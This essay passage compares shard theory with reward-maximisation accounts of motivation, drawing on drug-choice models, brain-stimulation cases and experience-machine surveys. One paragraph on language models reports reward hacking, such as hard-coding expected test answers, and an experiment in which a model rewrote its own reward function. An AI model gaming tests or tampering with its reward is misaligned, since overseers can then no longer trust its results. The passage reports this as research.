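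That can't be the whole explanation, since a person can know about a reward without trying it. The woman has heard of cocaine and could find some. Turner's better answer is that by the time people can foresee what a drug would do to them, they already care about other things, such as dogs, and don't want to become someone who no longer cares about them.

Turner expects people to care about reward to some extent, but less strongly than they care about other things. In a footnote, he also supposes that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry and needed the calories. This is a large concession, because most people making this choice would be acting like reward optimizers, at least if pleasure counts as reward. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error. He can still maintain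 that reward isn't people's main goal, but testing that would require a choice with more at stake.

### People who plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* limiting its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. He had earlier expected the main lessons to apply more widely, though the learning method would affect which values form. The limit matters a lot for a theory of human motivation because people also make model-based choices. If part of the brain predicts where each plan leads, estimates the reward and picks the plan with the highest estimate, then a person pursues expected reward regardless of what she was thinking about when she received past rewards.

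Byrnes suggests a way to accept the planning without accepting this conclusion. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he proposes that the brain evaluates a person's current thought rather than adding up future rewards. That thought may be a complicated plan with predicted consequences. To find out whether Carol will take cocaine, he says, we should ask whether the thought of taking it appeals to her, not whether cocaine would bring her reward or whether she expects it to.

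A shard theorist can accept this almost unchanged, by adding that shards determine which thoughts appeal. A defender of the planning version can accept it too, because on that view the value function makes thoughts appealing. They would disagree about what happens to the appeal over time. If learning keeps correcting it towards the reward that follows, Carol will come close to maximising reward wherever she has enough experience. If friends and juice keep their appeal long after they stop bringing reward, the shard picture describes her better.

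Even a purely model-free rule could produce a reward-seeker, because "model-free" describes how the learner is trained and not necessarily how it ends up making decisions. The rule in the baby example adjusts one number per situation, but it can also adjust a network with millions of numbers. Such a network may learn to plan internally because planning leads to more reward. It might then plan for reward, much as the learner with the two levers came to follow reward from one lever to the other.

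The best reply for people is that they form many values before they learn that brains have a reward system. A child loves juice and particular adults years before she finds this out, so she would have to weigh any plan to trigger the system against all the values she already has. Again, this counts more against the idea that people seek the reward signal than against the idea that they seek pleasure, because a toddler can look forward to having fun without knowing any neuroscience.

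Turner has had to give up the argument from timing for language models, because their training text describes reward before anyone rewards them. In 2025 he wrote that he considered reward-seeking in artificial systems likelier than he did in 2022, but he denied that "reward hacking" demonstrates it. In most reported cases, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. This behaviour could come from a goal of passing the test or a goal of getting reward. Tampering with the reward itself would be stronger evidence of reward-seeking. Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of cheating and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This result supports Turner only modestly,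 because a model could leave the function alone for many reasons and the experiment dates from 2024.

### Staying away from the electrode

Leo Gao, who also works on AI safety, agrees that people don't aim at reward, but he thinks Turner draws the wrong conclusions about wireheading. He divides the brain into the reward circuitry and the rest, which the circuitry trains. People identify with the trained part, so when a woman says she doesn't want an electrode, her answer comes from that part. Her reward circuitry is too simple to respond to an electrode she has only read about. But once the current was on, it would quickly rewire her to want more.

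On Gao's account, she avoids wireheading because she is cleverer than her reward circuitry and can keep the temptation out of reach. People become addicted when they fail to foresee the consequences. A more powerful learning process might find the electrode anyway.

One critic replied that credit assignment can only strengthen what a person has actually thought or done, so it cannot strengthen a plan she never tries. Gao answered, as a hypothetical, that reward circuitry could in principle plan a little itself and steer people towards addictive things before they noticed the danger. For humans, his account and Turner's largely agree, since both imply that a person is in little danger from the button until she presses it.

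### Inherited values

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that genes account for much of the difference between people's values. If the cortex started out nearly random, one might expect values to come mostly from experience. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. A large review of twin studies put average heritability at 0.49 across 17,804 traits. For political values it is about 0.4, and Miller cites studies that find some heritability in food preferences, religiosity and attitudes to dishonesty. Growing up in the same family usually makes little difference.

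Miller also argues that shard theorists get development backwards. If genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else, the influence of genes should shrink with age, but he says it often grows. His clearest example is intelligence, whose heritability rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. However, intelligence isn't a value, and he reports that the heritability of personality declines slightly with age.

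Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values and predicts no particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Miller's figures are therefore compatible with the theory but can't support it. Pope's own rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation.

Byrnes gave a more detailed reply in the discussion of Miller's essay. He said that only the fine wiring of the cortex has to be random, and that genes may well lay out the larger-scale connections. Genes can also give people different reward circuitry. Byrnes likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and he obviously doesn't have a gene for each. But genes that affect taste probably helped make him like the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty probably helped make him like the river. He would have liked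 the river a bit more if he had had his first kiss there.

In his essay, Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why parents have so little lasting influence. A parent may praise obedience a few times a day, usually without knowing what the child is thinking. A child who finds defiance rewarding in itself might have 3,000 defiant thoughts in the same day, each rewarded at exactly the right moment. As people grow up, they try new places, jobs and friends and tend to settle into whatever suits their own reward circuitry, so the heritability of values could easily rise with age.

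This answers Miller's objection to the random cortex, but it supports reward maximisation at least as much as shard theory. If adults gradually settle into the lives that their innate reward circuitry favours, their values follow reward in the long run. If strong early shards instead steered people away from anything likely to change their values, childhood would have lasting effects. Byrnes thinks such effects are exceptions, like regional accents and some childhood phobias. A shard theorist could reply that people resist only the changes they foresee, and that most changes in values are too gradual to notice.

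### Whether any of it is new

Some readers complain that the true parts of shard theory are old. One critic traces nearly all of them to earlier work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a device for predicting its own inputs, and to models of the mind as a collection of agents. Byrnes believes the shard theorists took much of their view of the cortex from him. Since at least 1999, computer scientists have studied "options", learned subroutines that a controller can switch on and off.

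Lampreys choose between behaviours through a similar kind of bidding. In *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet describes how separate regions of this parasitic fish's brain each control one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing. The regions send bids to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest through and blocks the rest. A nearby predator strengthens the bid for fleeing.

Shard theory may still be true, and its resemblance to a real nervous system counts slightly in its favour. But its new vocabulary is less precise than the older terms and makes the older evidence harder to find. Guyenet's bidders are identifiable brain regions, whereas Pope and Turner do not define shards in a way that would let a neuroscientist identify one, so for now researchers can only infer them from behaviour.

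### What the authors leave out

Pope, Turner and their collaborators present the theory as unfinished. They don't explain imitation, although children copy adults without any obvious reward and may pick up values along with the behaviour. They also say little about top-down influences in the brain, which might spread a value well beyond the situations where a person learned it.

The shard account also sets aside learned reinforcers. Dopamine neurons respond to cues that predict juice as well as to the juice itself, which suggests that predicting a reward can reinforce behaviour. If such predictions drive much of the reinforcement, a person's values depend heavily on their estimates of future reward, and shard theory becomes more like the planning version.

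Udell only sketches an account of moral reflection. Each shard matters in its own range of situations, and a person may look for a single rule that satisfies every shard within its range. The shards don't constrain what the rule implies outside those ranges. He compares this to the search for a moral theory that agrees with all our intuitions, which nobody has found. The sketch doesn't explain why an argument would lead someone to give up a strong intuition.

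Udell considers the largest gap in shard theory to be its account of how people get better at credit assignment as they age. A woman of forty may realise that a quarrel ten years ago was her own fault and behave differently from then on, although nothing has happened to punish her. A built-in process that looks back thirty seconds couldn't produce this change, because it has no access to what she has since understood. Udell speculates that shards get better at controlling which thoughts and memories the brain goes on learning from. He calls this underexplained and admits that unsolved problems like it might well falsify the theory.

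## What each picture predicts about drugs, value drift and moral change

When a man turns down heroin, a defender of reward maximisation can say that the man expected more reward from staying sober, and a shard theorist can say that the man's attachment to his family outweighed the pull of the drug. As with the donut in the bakery, neither explanation can be proved wrong as it stands.

### Why choices alone can't settle it

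Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There is always at least one, because if every outcome brings zero reward, every policy is optimal, including the man's. His policy is also optimal under a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else.

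The problem gets worse if he may also be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a person's wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the result, p(R), and for any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R. The man may dislike heroin and choose well, love heroin and have a planner that always picks the worst option, or want nothing and have a planner that produces refusals regardless.

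The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and they find that it doesn't help. Two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, turn the man who hates heroin and chooses well into the man who loves it and chooses badly. The explanation on which he wants nothing is probably shorter than the sensible one, because it only has to reproduce his behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to describe his biases, down to details such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (They argue for this last point informally and do not prove it.)

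An assumption about how wants produce choices would help more than watching him for longer, since the result already assumes an observer who knows what he would do in every situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume that an agent chooses partly at random, in a known way that makes better options more likely. They show that its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can then identify the reward function. Experimenters can do something similar by recording what each account predicts and then changing the situation.

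A defender of reward maximisation therefore has to measure reward separately from choice, for example by recording brain activity, asking people how much pleasure they feel, or measuring what the body lacks. Shard theorists can use a person's history of reinforcement, and in the online discussion of Udell's overview, one defender argues that this limits what the theory can explain. People in well-known experiments obeyed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat, which the defender attributes to a lifetime of reinforcement for deferring to people like him. Shard theory couldn't explain people becoming unusually deferential around chihuahuas. That is a real restriction, but a reward maximiser who had learned which people it is rewarding to obey would behave the same way.

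Knowing the brain's learning algorithm wouldn't settle the question either. A model-free rule can produce a reward-seeker, as in the two-lever example, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* adds that a model-based rule may produce an agent that doesn't optimise reward.

### A drug offer in numbers

Suppose someone offers the man a single dose of a drug. It would bring him 10 units of reward today and cost him 2 units on every later day. If refusing counts as 0, a reward maximiser scores the dose at

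10 − 2(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 10 − 2γ / (1 − γ)

With a daily discount factor of 0.9, this is 10 − 18 = −8, so he refuses. With a factor of 0.8, it is 10 − 8 = +2, so he accepts. The break-even point is about 0.83. Someone with a factor of 0.9 is still very impatient, since he gives a reward a month away only about 4 per cent of the weight of the same reward today. So a maximiser needs very little foresight to refuse a drug that does lasting harm.

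For the shard agent, the numbers measure how strongly each shard pushes for or against a plan, not how much reward he expects. When he imagines taking the dose, his family shard contributes −6, his work shard −3 and his pleasure shard +4. The total is −5, so he also refuses.

Suppose he takes it anyway, perhaps at a party, and the reward builds a drug shard. Near the people and places he associates with the drug, this shard adds 8, which brings the total to +3, and he accepts. Elsewhere it adds only 1, the total is −4, and he refuses. This could explain why, as Udell describes, someone might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. At home, the drinker doesn't want to drink and can plan a route that avoids the bar. If he walks past it, the drinking shard activates and he goes in.

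A maximiser can show the same pattern if craving is unpleasant enough. Suppose the total value of drinking is −8, of standing outside the bar without going in −12, and of staying away 0. At the bar he drinks, because −8 is better than −12. At home he plans to stay away, because 0 is better than either. The maximiser's explanation requires measurable misery outside the bar, whereas a shard could draw him in without making him miserable. If drinkers relapsed near familiar cues while reporting little discomfort, that would favour shards, assuming their reports were accurate.

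### The same offer without the costs

The two accounts' predictions differ more clearly if the offer does no later harm. Suppose a device can give the man 10 units of reward signal every day for life, while his ordinary life gives him 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted totals are 100 for the device and 30 for ordinary life. With a factor of 0.8, they are 50 and 15. The device gives him more every day, so a signal-seeker accepts it at any discount factor, and a defender of the reward-maximisation account can no longer explain a refusal by adjusting that factor.

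The shard agent's answer depends on what else would change. If he would spend his days with the device and neglect his family and work, the total is still −5 and he refuses. If the device would run unnoticed while he lived as before, his family and work shards don't weigh against it, and the pleasure shard pushes him to accept. A useful experiment must therefore offer the signal in place of the things he cares about, rather than in addition to them.

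The planning version allows either answer. His value function has never learned from such a device, so it may give the plan a low score, leading him to refuse. If he tries the device, the reward will raise that score. The shard picture also predicts that he will want the device more after using it, because use would build a shard for it. His first, informed choice is therefore the useful evidence. A refusal would count against the signal-seeking version but wouldn't distinguish between the other two.

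### Whether refusing heroin is "inexplicable"

Udell makes a much stronger claim about ordinary drugs. Heroin strongly activates the circuits that reinforce behaviour, yet most people don't take it, which he calls "inexplicable" if people are trying to get reward. His explanation, much like Turner's, is that people foresee how the drug would displace what they already care about.

The claim is false for a maximiser with modest foresight, who refuses the drug offer because −8 is less than 0. Real heroin also carries risks of arrest, overdose and withdrawal, and many people don't know where to buy it. The claim works better against a signal-seeker who expects a lifelong supply at full strength with few drawbacks, but hardly anyone who considers heroin expects that.

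The refusal doesn't show that shards are bargaining either. A commenter on the overview points out that an agent with one stable goal other than reward would refuse too. Someone who cared only about proving theorems would avoid heroin because he would prove fewer afterwards. A person who refuses could also have had many attachments that merged into one consistent goal years ago. To support separate shards, we would need to find that his answer changes with his surroundings in ways that one goal can't explain.

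Still, there is a good test behind the overstated claim. Researchers could ask people whether they would take a drug that is safe, free and pleasant for life but would make them stop caring about their friends. If people ultimately want only pleasure, losing interest in their friends matters to them only if it reduces their pleasure. If they value their friends for their own sake, they have a reason to refuse even if they believe the drug would make them happier. But answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would do, and many would suspect a hidden catch.

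### Value drift

Value drift is a lasting change in what a person cares about. Shard theorists define it as a substantial shift in the balance between the shards active in everyday situations. Both a strong drug and a job can cause it.

Udell describes a student who turns down an offer from a top law school. The pay from a legal career would help her achieve her other goals, but she dislikes her egotistical streak and worries that the career would strengthen it. Udell thinks her choice would be mysterious if she had a fixed utility function, because she would then treat the career only as a means to her goals. On the shard picture, her other values lead her to decline before the career can strengthen her egotism and weaken their influence.

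A signal-seeker should have the opposite attitude. Suppose her present life brings 3 units of reward a day, and life as an egotistical lawyer would bring 5 because she would come to enjoy the status. For her, that change in tastes is an advantage. She might still decline if she expected to lose her friends and end up with 2, so a test has to use a change that would leave her at least as happy as before. The planning version predicts something closer to the shard picture, because her current value function may assign a low value to becoming an egotist, however much she would enjoy it later.

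Suppose she goes after all. She used to love giving free legal help to tenants, but nobody at the firm cares about it. If she expected a reward of 5 each time and now gets 0, prediction-error learning with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces her estimate to about 1.7 after ten attempts and 0.6 after twenty. Under the simple REINFORCE rule from the baby example, a reward of 0 changes nothing, so she would stay just as inclined to help tenants until she was punished for it or another shard became stronger. But many policy-gradient methods first subtract the expected reward, and under those a reward of 0 would also weaken the tendency. Shard theorists would have to specify which rule they mean before the persistence of old values could count strongly for or against their theory.

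The shard picture predicts both that new surroundings will change people and that people will resist changes they foresee. Together, these predictions could explain almost anything, because we could say that a lawyer whose values changed didn't foresee it and that a student who avoided the profession did. Asking people beforehand how they expect to change, and whether they would mind, would make the predictions testable. Those who expect an unwelcome change should tend to avoid the profession even when the pay is good, and unforeseen changes should happen mostly to those who enter it.

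One of the shard theorists' examples makes this harder to test. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. Converting would please him, but her other values would oppose it if she considered it openly. Instead, she finds innocent reasons to go to church with him, such as respect or curiosity. She enjoys going, becomes attached to religion as a result, and eventually converts. On this account, her desire for Rick's approval shaped the plan and kept her from noticing its purpose.

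One reader objected that all of Alice's shards rely on the same world model. If it predicts that churchgoing will convert her, her atheism should count against churchgoing whatever reason she gives for it. Another suggested that she took a series of small steps, each acceptable to all her values at the time, with no hidden plan. The second explanation seems better because it is simpler and makes the clearer prediction that gradual changes will meet less resistance than sudden ones, even when they end in the same place.

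### Moral change

The effect of moral arguments is hard for any theory based on reward to explain, because an argument can change what someone does before any reward follows. For example, a student who likes bacon might stop eating it after hearing an argument that pigs suffer on farms.

A signal-seeker would stop eating bacon only if the argument changed how much pleasure she expected, say because she would now feel guilty eating it or expect her friends to approve of her stopping. In the planning version, the argument can work more directly. She learns something about where bacon comes from, the thought of eating it scores lower, and she stops. If the argument changed her estimate of eating meat in general, she should also rate sausages and burgers differently.

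In the shard picture, an argument can bring an existing value to bear on a new situation. Suppose the student's liking for bacon counts +4 towards eating it in the canteen, and her concern for animals counts −6, but only when she thinks of the pig. Before the argument she doesn't think of it, so the total is +4 and she eats the bacon. Afterwards she does, so the total is −2 and she eats something else, though her values haven't changed. The same argument wouldn't move a student who had never cared about animals, and this student might go back to bacon as her memory of it faded. Her new diet could last if it brought its own rewards, such as good meals or vegetarian friends.

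It is less clear whether an argument could change the strength of her values without any reward. Pope and colleagues suggest that negotiation between shards might explain how moral reflection changes people's values, as well as akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgement. But when a reader pressed Udell on whether thinking alone could strengthen or weaken a shard, he was unsure. He considered denying that people can uproot their values just by sitting and reflecting. If shard theorists took that position, a lasting change in values produced by argument alone would be evidence against their theory.

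### Five tests

There are five tests of the two models: the drug offer, moral argument, changing what a thing is worth, changing the surroundings, and adding or removing reward.

Suppose a doctor tells the woman from the pizza shop that cheese will now make her ill. If she is a signal-seeker and believes the doctor, she stops going at once. In the planning version, she stops once she updates her estimate of how good the evening will be, which may take a while if she is relying on an old one. A simple shard, which links a cue to a movement, would keep her reaching for the slice. A more sophisticated shard would still favour pizza, but her dislike of stomach ache might outweigh it. The reverse case, in which her body suddenly needs a food she has always found disgusting, is more revealing. A brain that evaluates imagined outcomes by present need could make her want it straight away, whereas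 a shard for it shouldn't exist until she has tasted it and found it good.

Changing a person's surroundings can distinguish the accounts only if other things stay equal. If a drug user moves to a new country where the drug is just as pleasant, cheap and easy to get, and the alternatives are no better, the signal-seeking version predicts that they will keep using. If the old cues were sustaining the habit, use should fall and then return when the cues do.

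The shard picture predicts that the effect of artificially added reward will depend on what the person believes is happening. Shard theorists imagine captors who blindfold someone and stimulate his taste buds so that he believes he is licking a lollipop. They argue that he wouldn't value electrical stimulation of his tongue afterwards, because he didn't know it was happening. Similarly, a drug that secretly boosted the reward signal during card games should make people fonder of cards. The planning version also predicts this at first, since the games would seem more rewarding than expected. But it predicts that the fondness will fade after the drug stops, as people's estimate of the games' reward is corrected, while a shard may last longer.

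| Test | Signal-seeking version | Planning version | Shard picture | Where the predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling without the thing | Accepts at any discount factor if the feeling is stronger every day and has no later costs | May refuse an untried offer; wants it more after trying it | May refuse if accepting means giving up things already cared about; wants it more after trying it | All can accept a feeling added to an otherwise unchanged life |
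| Changed worth | Stops once the person knows that the reward has gone | Stops once the estimate reflects the news; may want a newly needed food before tasting it | Simple shards persist in familiar settings; a newly needed food has no pull until tasted | All predict stopping after enough bad experiences |
| Changed context | Use continues if pleasure, price, access and alternatives stay the same | Use falls if old cues had raised the estimate | Use falls away from the cues and returns near them | All predict less use where the drug costs more or the alternatives are better |
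| Reward added or removed | Follows the reward as soon as the person notices the change | Interest rises, then fades as the estimate corrects itself | Interest attaches to what the person thought they were doing and may outlast the reward | All predict more of an activity that the person notices has become more rewarding |
| Argument alone | Works only by changing expected pleasure or signal | Works at once if it changes how the imagined outcome scores | Works by engaging an existing value, mainly where something brings the argument to mind | All predict change if the argument also leads the person to expect guilt or approval |

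## Offering the feeling without the thing: brain stimulation, the experience machine and helping

The cleanest test of the signal-seeking version would offer people a lifetime of the feeling in exchange for the things that normally bring it, but nobody has a safe device that could do this. Electrodes in the brain come closest, though the evidence about them comes from animals and from people who were already ill.

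### Rats and patients with electrodes

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds watched a rat explore an open field, pressing a button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, recounts that the rat kept returning to where it had last received a shock. Olds repeated the shocks only there, and went home convinced that he had made a real discovery. He and Peter Milner then put rats in a chamber where they could give themselves the current. Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's textbook illustration *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

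The title of Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, describes an effect on behaviour, that the current made rats repeat whatever had brought it. Two years later Olds wrote a magazine article called "Pleasure centers in the brain", and many people have since understood the experiments in terms of pleasure. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with bringing pleasure into the brain. But the rats' lever-pressing shows only that the current strengthened that behaviour. If Berridge and colleagues are right that pursuit and enjoyment can occur separately in rats, a rat might press all day and enjoy very little of it.

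People can describe what the current feels like. In New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients and let some of them control the current. *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1963) reported self-stimulation in a human being. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, from the same year, Heath described two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of them most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about to recover a memory. He never quite recovered it, which frustrated him, but he kept pressing. Another patient, known as B-19, reported pleasure and warmth in 1972, and he protested whenever Heath's team took the device away.

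It is doubtful how freely these patients could have refused. They were seriously ill, the surgery was dangerous, and the benefits were speculative. The experiment on B-19, a gay man, was part of an attempt to make him heterosexual. These are mainly objections to doing the work at all, but they also weaken it as evidence, because patients who depend on a doctor have reasons to say what the doctor wants to hear.

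The best-documented human case came about by accident. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, quotes the details. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She wore a sore into the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Over two years she developed frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

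It is hard to say whether she was after pleasure. The erotic sensations suggest that she was, at least at first, but people don't usually beg others to take away something they simply enjoy. The view that people seek the reward signal itself, and not the pleasure, allows for joyless use but doesn't by itself explain the begging. Perhaps she foresaw that the anxiety would outweigh any benefit from the current, but then she should have left the device where it was. A shard theorist would say that her concern for her family had more influence when she wasn't craving the current. This explanation seems a little more natural, though a maximiser who finds craving unpleasant enough can alternate in the same way, as with the drinker outside the bar.

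More importantly, all these subjects had already received the current when they began to seek it. Portenoy and colleagues conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, which both models predict. The electrode cases therefore show how strong a new desire the signal can create, but not whether people wanted the signal all along. To test that, we would need to see what informed people choose before they have ever been stimulated. Surgeons don't offer such electrodes to healthy people, so the evidence comes from hypothetical offers.

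### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. He took this to show that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

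Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. Refusals to plug in are indirect evidence about well-being, because people can want things that are bad for them. They are more direct evidence about psychological hedonism, which is a claim about what people want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says that psychological hedonists can explain the refusals only by appealing to unconscious desires for pleasure, which nobody has shown to exist.

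Most people do refuse the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year students in two philosophy and two marketing classes. Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused seemed to reject the terms of the scenario. For example, some worried that the machine would break down, which Nozick had tried to rule out. But if we exclude these 22 or so students, 44 of the remaining 57 still refused (77 per cent).

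Other students said that they had responsibilities to other people. Nozick tells his readers to ignore this, since everyone else can plug in too, and philosophers who study well-being treat such answers as a mistake. But the answers are legitimate for a theory of motivation, where the question is whether people want anything other than pleasure. A student who would give up a lifetime of pleasure because his family needs him is claiming that he does.

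### Already in the machine

A more serious objection is that people may prefer whatever they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the offer. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and that they could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent wanted to return to reality when they were told nothing about life outside, 13 per cent when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

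Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. Still, if reality mattered to people as much as Nozick thought, far more than half should have chosen to leave the machine for Monaco. If they wanted only pleasure, and expected a millionaire's life to be more pleasant than their own, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave.

De Brigard explained the result by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He still holds a version of this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds that people may also be averse to risk and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning there. There is plenty of other evidence that people dislike swapping what they have. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students were randomly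 given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could exchange it for the other for free. Only about 10 per cent did, although about half should have wanted to.

Whether this is a bias depends on what we are trying to find out. A philosopher who wants to know whether reality is good for people has to remove the influence of familiarity. But a shard theorist expects people to be attached to the particular life that reinforced them, with its friends, places and habits, and would count some of De Brigard's findings as evidence of that attachment. The mugs are a reason not to count all of them, because nobody has had time to build a shard for a mug they received a few minutes ago. Some of the reluctance must come from a more general dislike of losing things, which shard theory doesn't explain.

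A signal-seeker can appeal to caution, since a familiar life is less risky than an unfamiliar one. This argument works reasonably well for the Monaco case, but it is less convincing for Nozick's original machine, which guarantees whatever experiences the person likes best.

### Reality or the people in it

Leaving the machine in De Brigard's scenarios probably means losing everyone you know. Weijers had imagined a case that makes this loss explicit. You take a pill that wakes you in reality, where life is slightly duller and nearly all your friends and family turn out to be in machines of their own or not to exist. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realise he isn't the man you know as Dad. Weijers says far more people choose the machine in this case than in Nozick's, though this was only his impression from presenting both.

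In 2011 the philosopher Basil Smith tested a related idea on a more varied group than students. He emphasised that returning to reality would mean starting life again from nothing, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Weijers compares this with the 59 per cent who chose to stay in a version of De Brigard's scenario that stressed how different life outside would be.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, slides from a workshop talk, Weijers (2018) tried to separate the value of reality from the value of relationships. He asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine that made life much more enjoyable and spared them illness and disability. Inside, they would meet improved versions of their favourite people but no real ones. Of this group, 42 per cent said yes. He then asked another 101 people the same question, but told them that all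 their family and friends had already decided to enter machines of their own and would never be in contact again, inside or outside. This time 68 per cent said yes.

So reality was much less attractive once the people in it had gone. We would expect this if people are attached to their friends and not to contact with reality in the abstract, but also if they are signal-seekers, because reality without friends would be less pleasant. The 26-point shift is therefore little help in deciding which picture is right. The stronger evidence against signal-seeking is that 58 per cent refused the first offer, even though Weijers had promised them a much more enjoyable life.

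In an analysis of the first survey that also included answers about purpose, optimism and so on, people who said their relationships were supportive and rewarding were more willing to enter the machine. A shard theorist would have guessed the opposite, because attachments are supposed to keep people out. Weijers tried many variables and hadn't yet corrected for that, so the result may be chance, but anyone who cites the survey as evidence for the role of attachments should mention it.

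### Choosing for a stranger

In his earlier study, Weijers tried to remove the influence of familiarity by asking about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it, and nearly all his best experiences took place in the machine. Students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's scenario. Weijers later attributed 16 points of the gap of about 40 to reducing irrelevant features of the scenario, 12 to having students choose for a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly between the machine and reality.

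The result is awkward for philosophers who thought the machine refuted hedonism, but it is weaker evidence about motivation, because people who advise a stranger to enter the machine aren't giving up anyone they love. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. Löhr treats this as a possible sign of bias, and found that philosophers were not much better than other people at answering consistently. But we would also expect people to answer differently for themselves and for a stranger if they want to keep their own attachments and have no reason to care about the stranger's.

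Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris's choice isn't a fair test even of hedonism, because the machine offers him far more pleasure than reality does. Someone could care about both pleasure and reality and think that the extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. De Brigard's results fit this reading, since many more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

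Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way and had spent half of his most enjoyable moments in the machine and half in real life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. If people thought only pleasure mattered for Boris, they should have been indifferent and split roughly evenly. The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", but Rowland had asked everyone to explain their answer, and only one of the 73 said they would have ticked such a box.

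This is good evidence that most people value reality for its own sake, at least when they judge what is good for someone else, but it doesn't show how much they value it. When two options are otherwise equal, a very slight preference is enough to decide between them. Someone who would give up reality for one extra pleasant afternoon a year would answer Rowland's question the same way as someone who wouldn't give it up for anything.

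### A pill instead of a tank

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive offers. In their short version of Nozick's scenario, 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine. When they offered a pill that produced pleasant experiences, 53 per cent accepted. A person who takes the pill still perceives the world as it is and keeps the same friends and job, but feels much better about all of it.

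The pill resembles the device that runs unnoticed while someone lives as before, which everyone in this dispute can accept. As expected, it was more popular than the machine. A signal-seeker should take both if they deliver the same pleasure. A shard theorist predicts the difference, since the pill takes away much less of what people already care about. It is less clear why 47 per cent refused even the pill. They may have thought of addictive drugs and doubted its safety, or wanted their feelings to fit their circumstances. Someone who values grieving for a dead friend, for instance, has a reason not to feel wonderful at the funeral.

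Smith objects more generally that people filling in these surveys can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really has to choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, because people judge more rationally when little is at stake, and that the surveys were never meant to predict what anyone would do. That is a fair defence of the surveys as a guide to what is good for people, but we want to know what people would do, so Smith's objection still applies. A student who refuses the machine in a survey might accept it after a bad year if it were really available.

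### Why the planning version survives

Taken at face value, the refusals count against the view that we ultimately want pleasure or the reward signal, but not against the planning version, because a learned estimate of reward can be wrong about new things.

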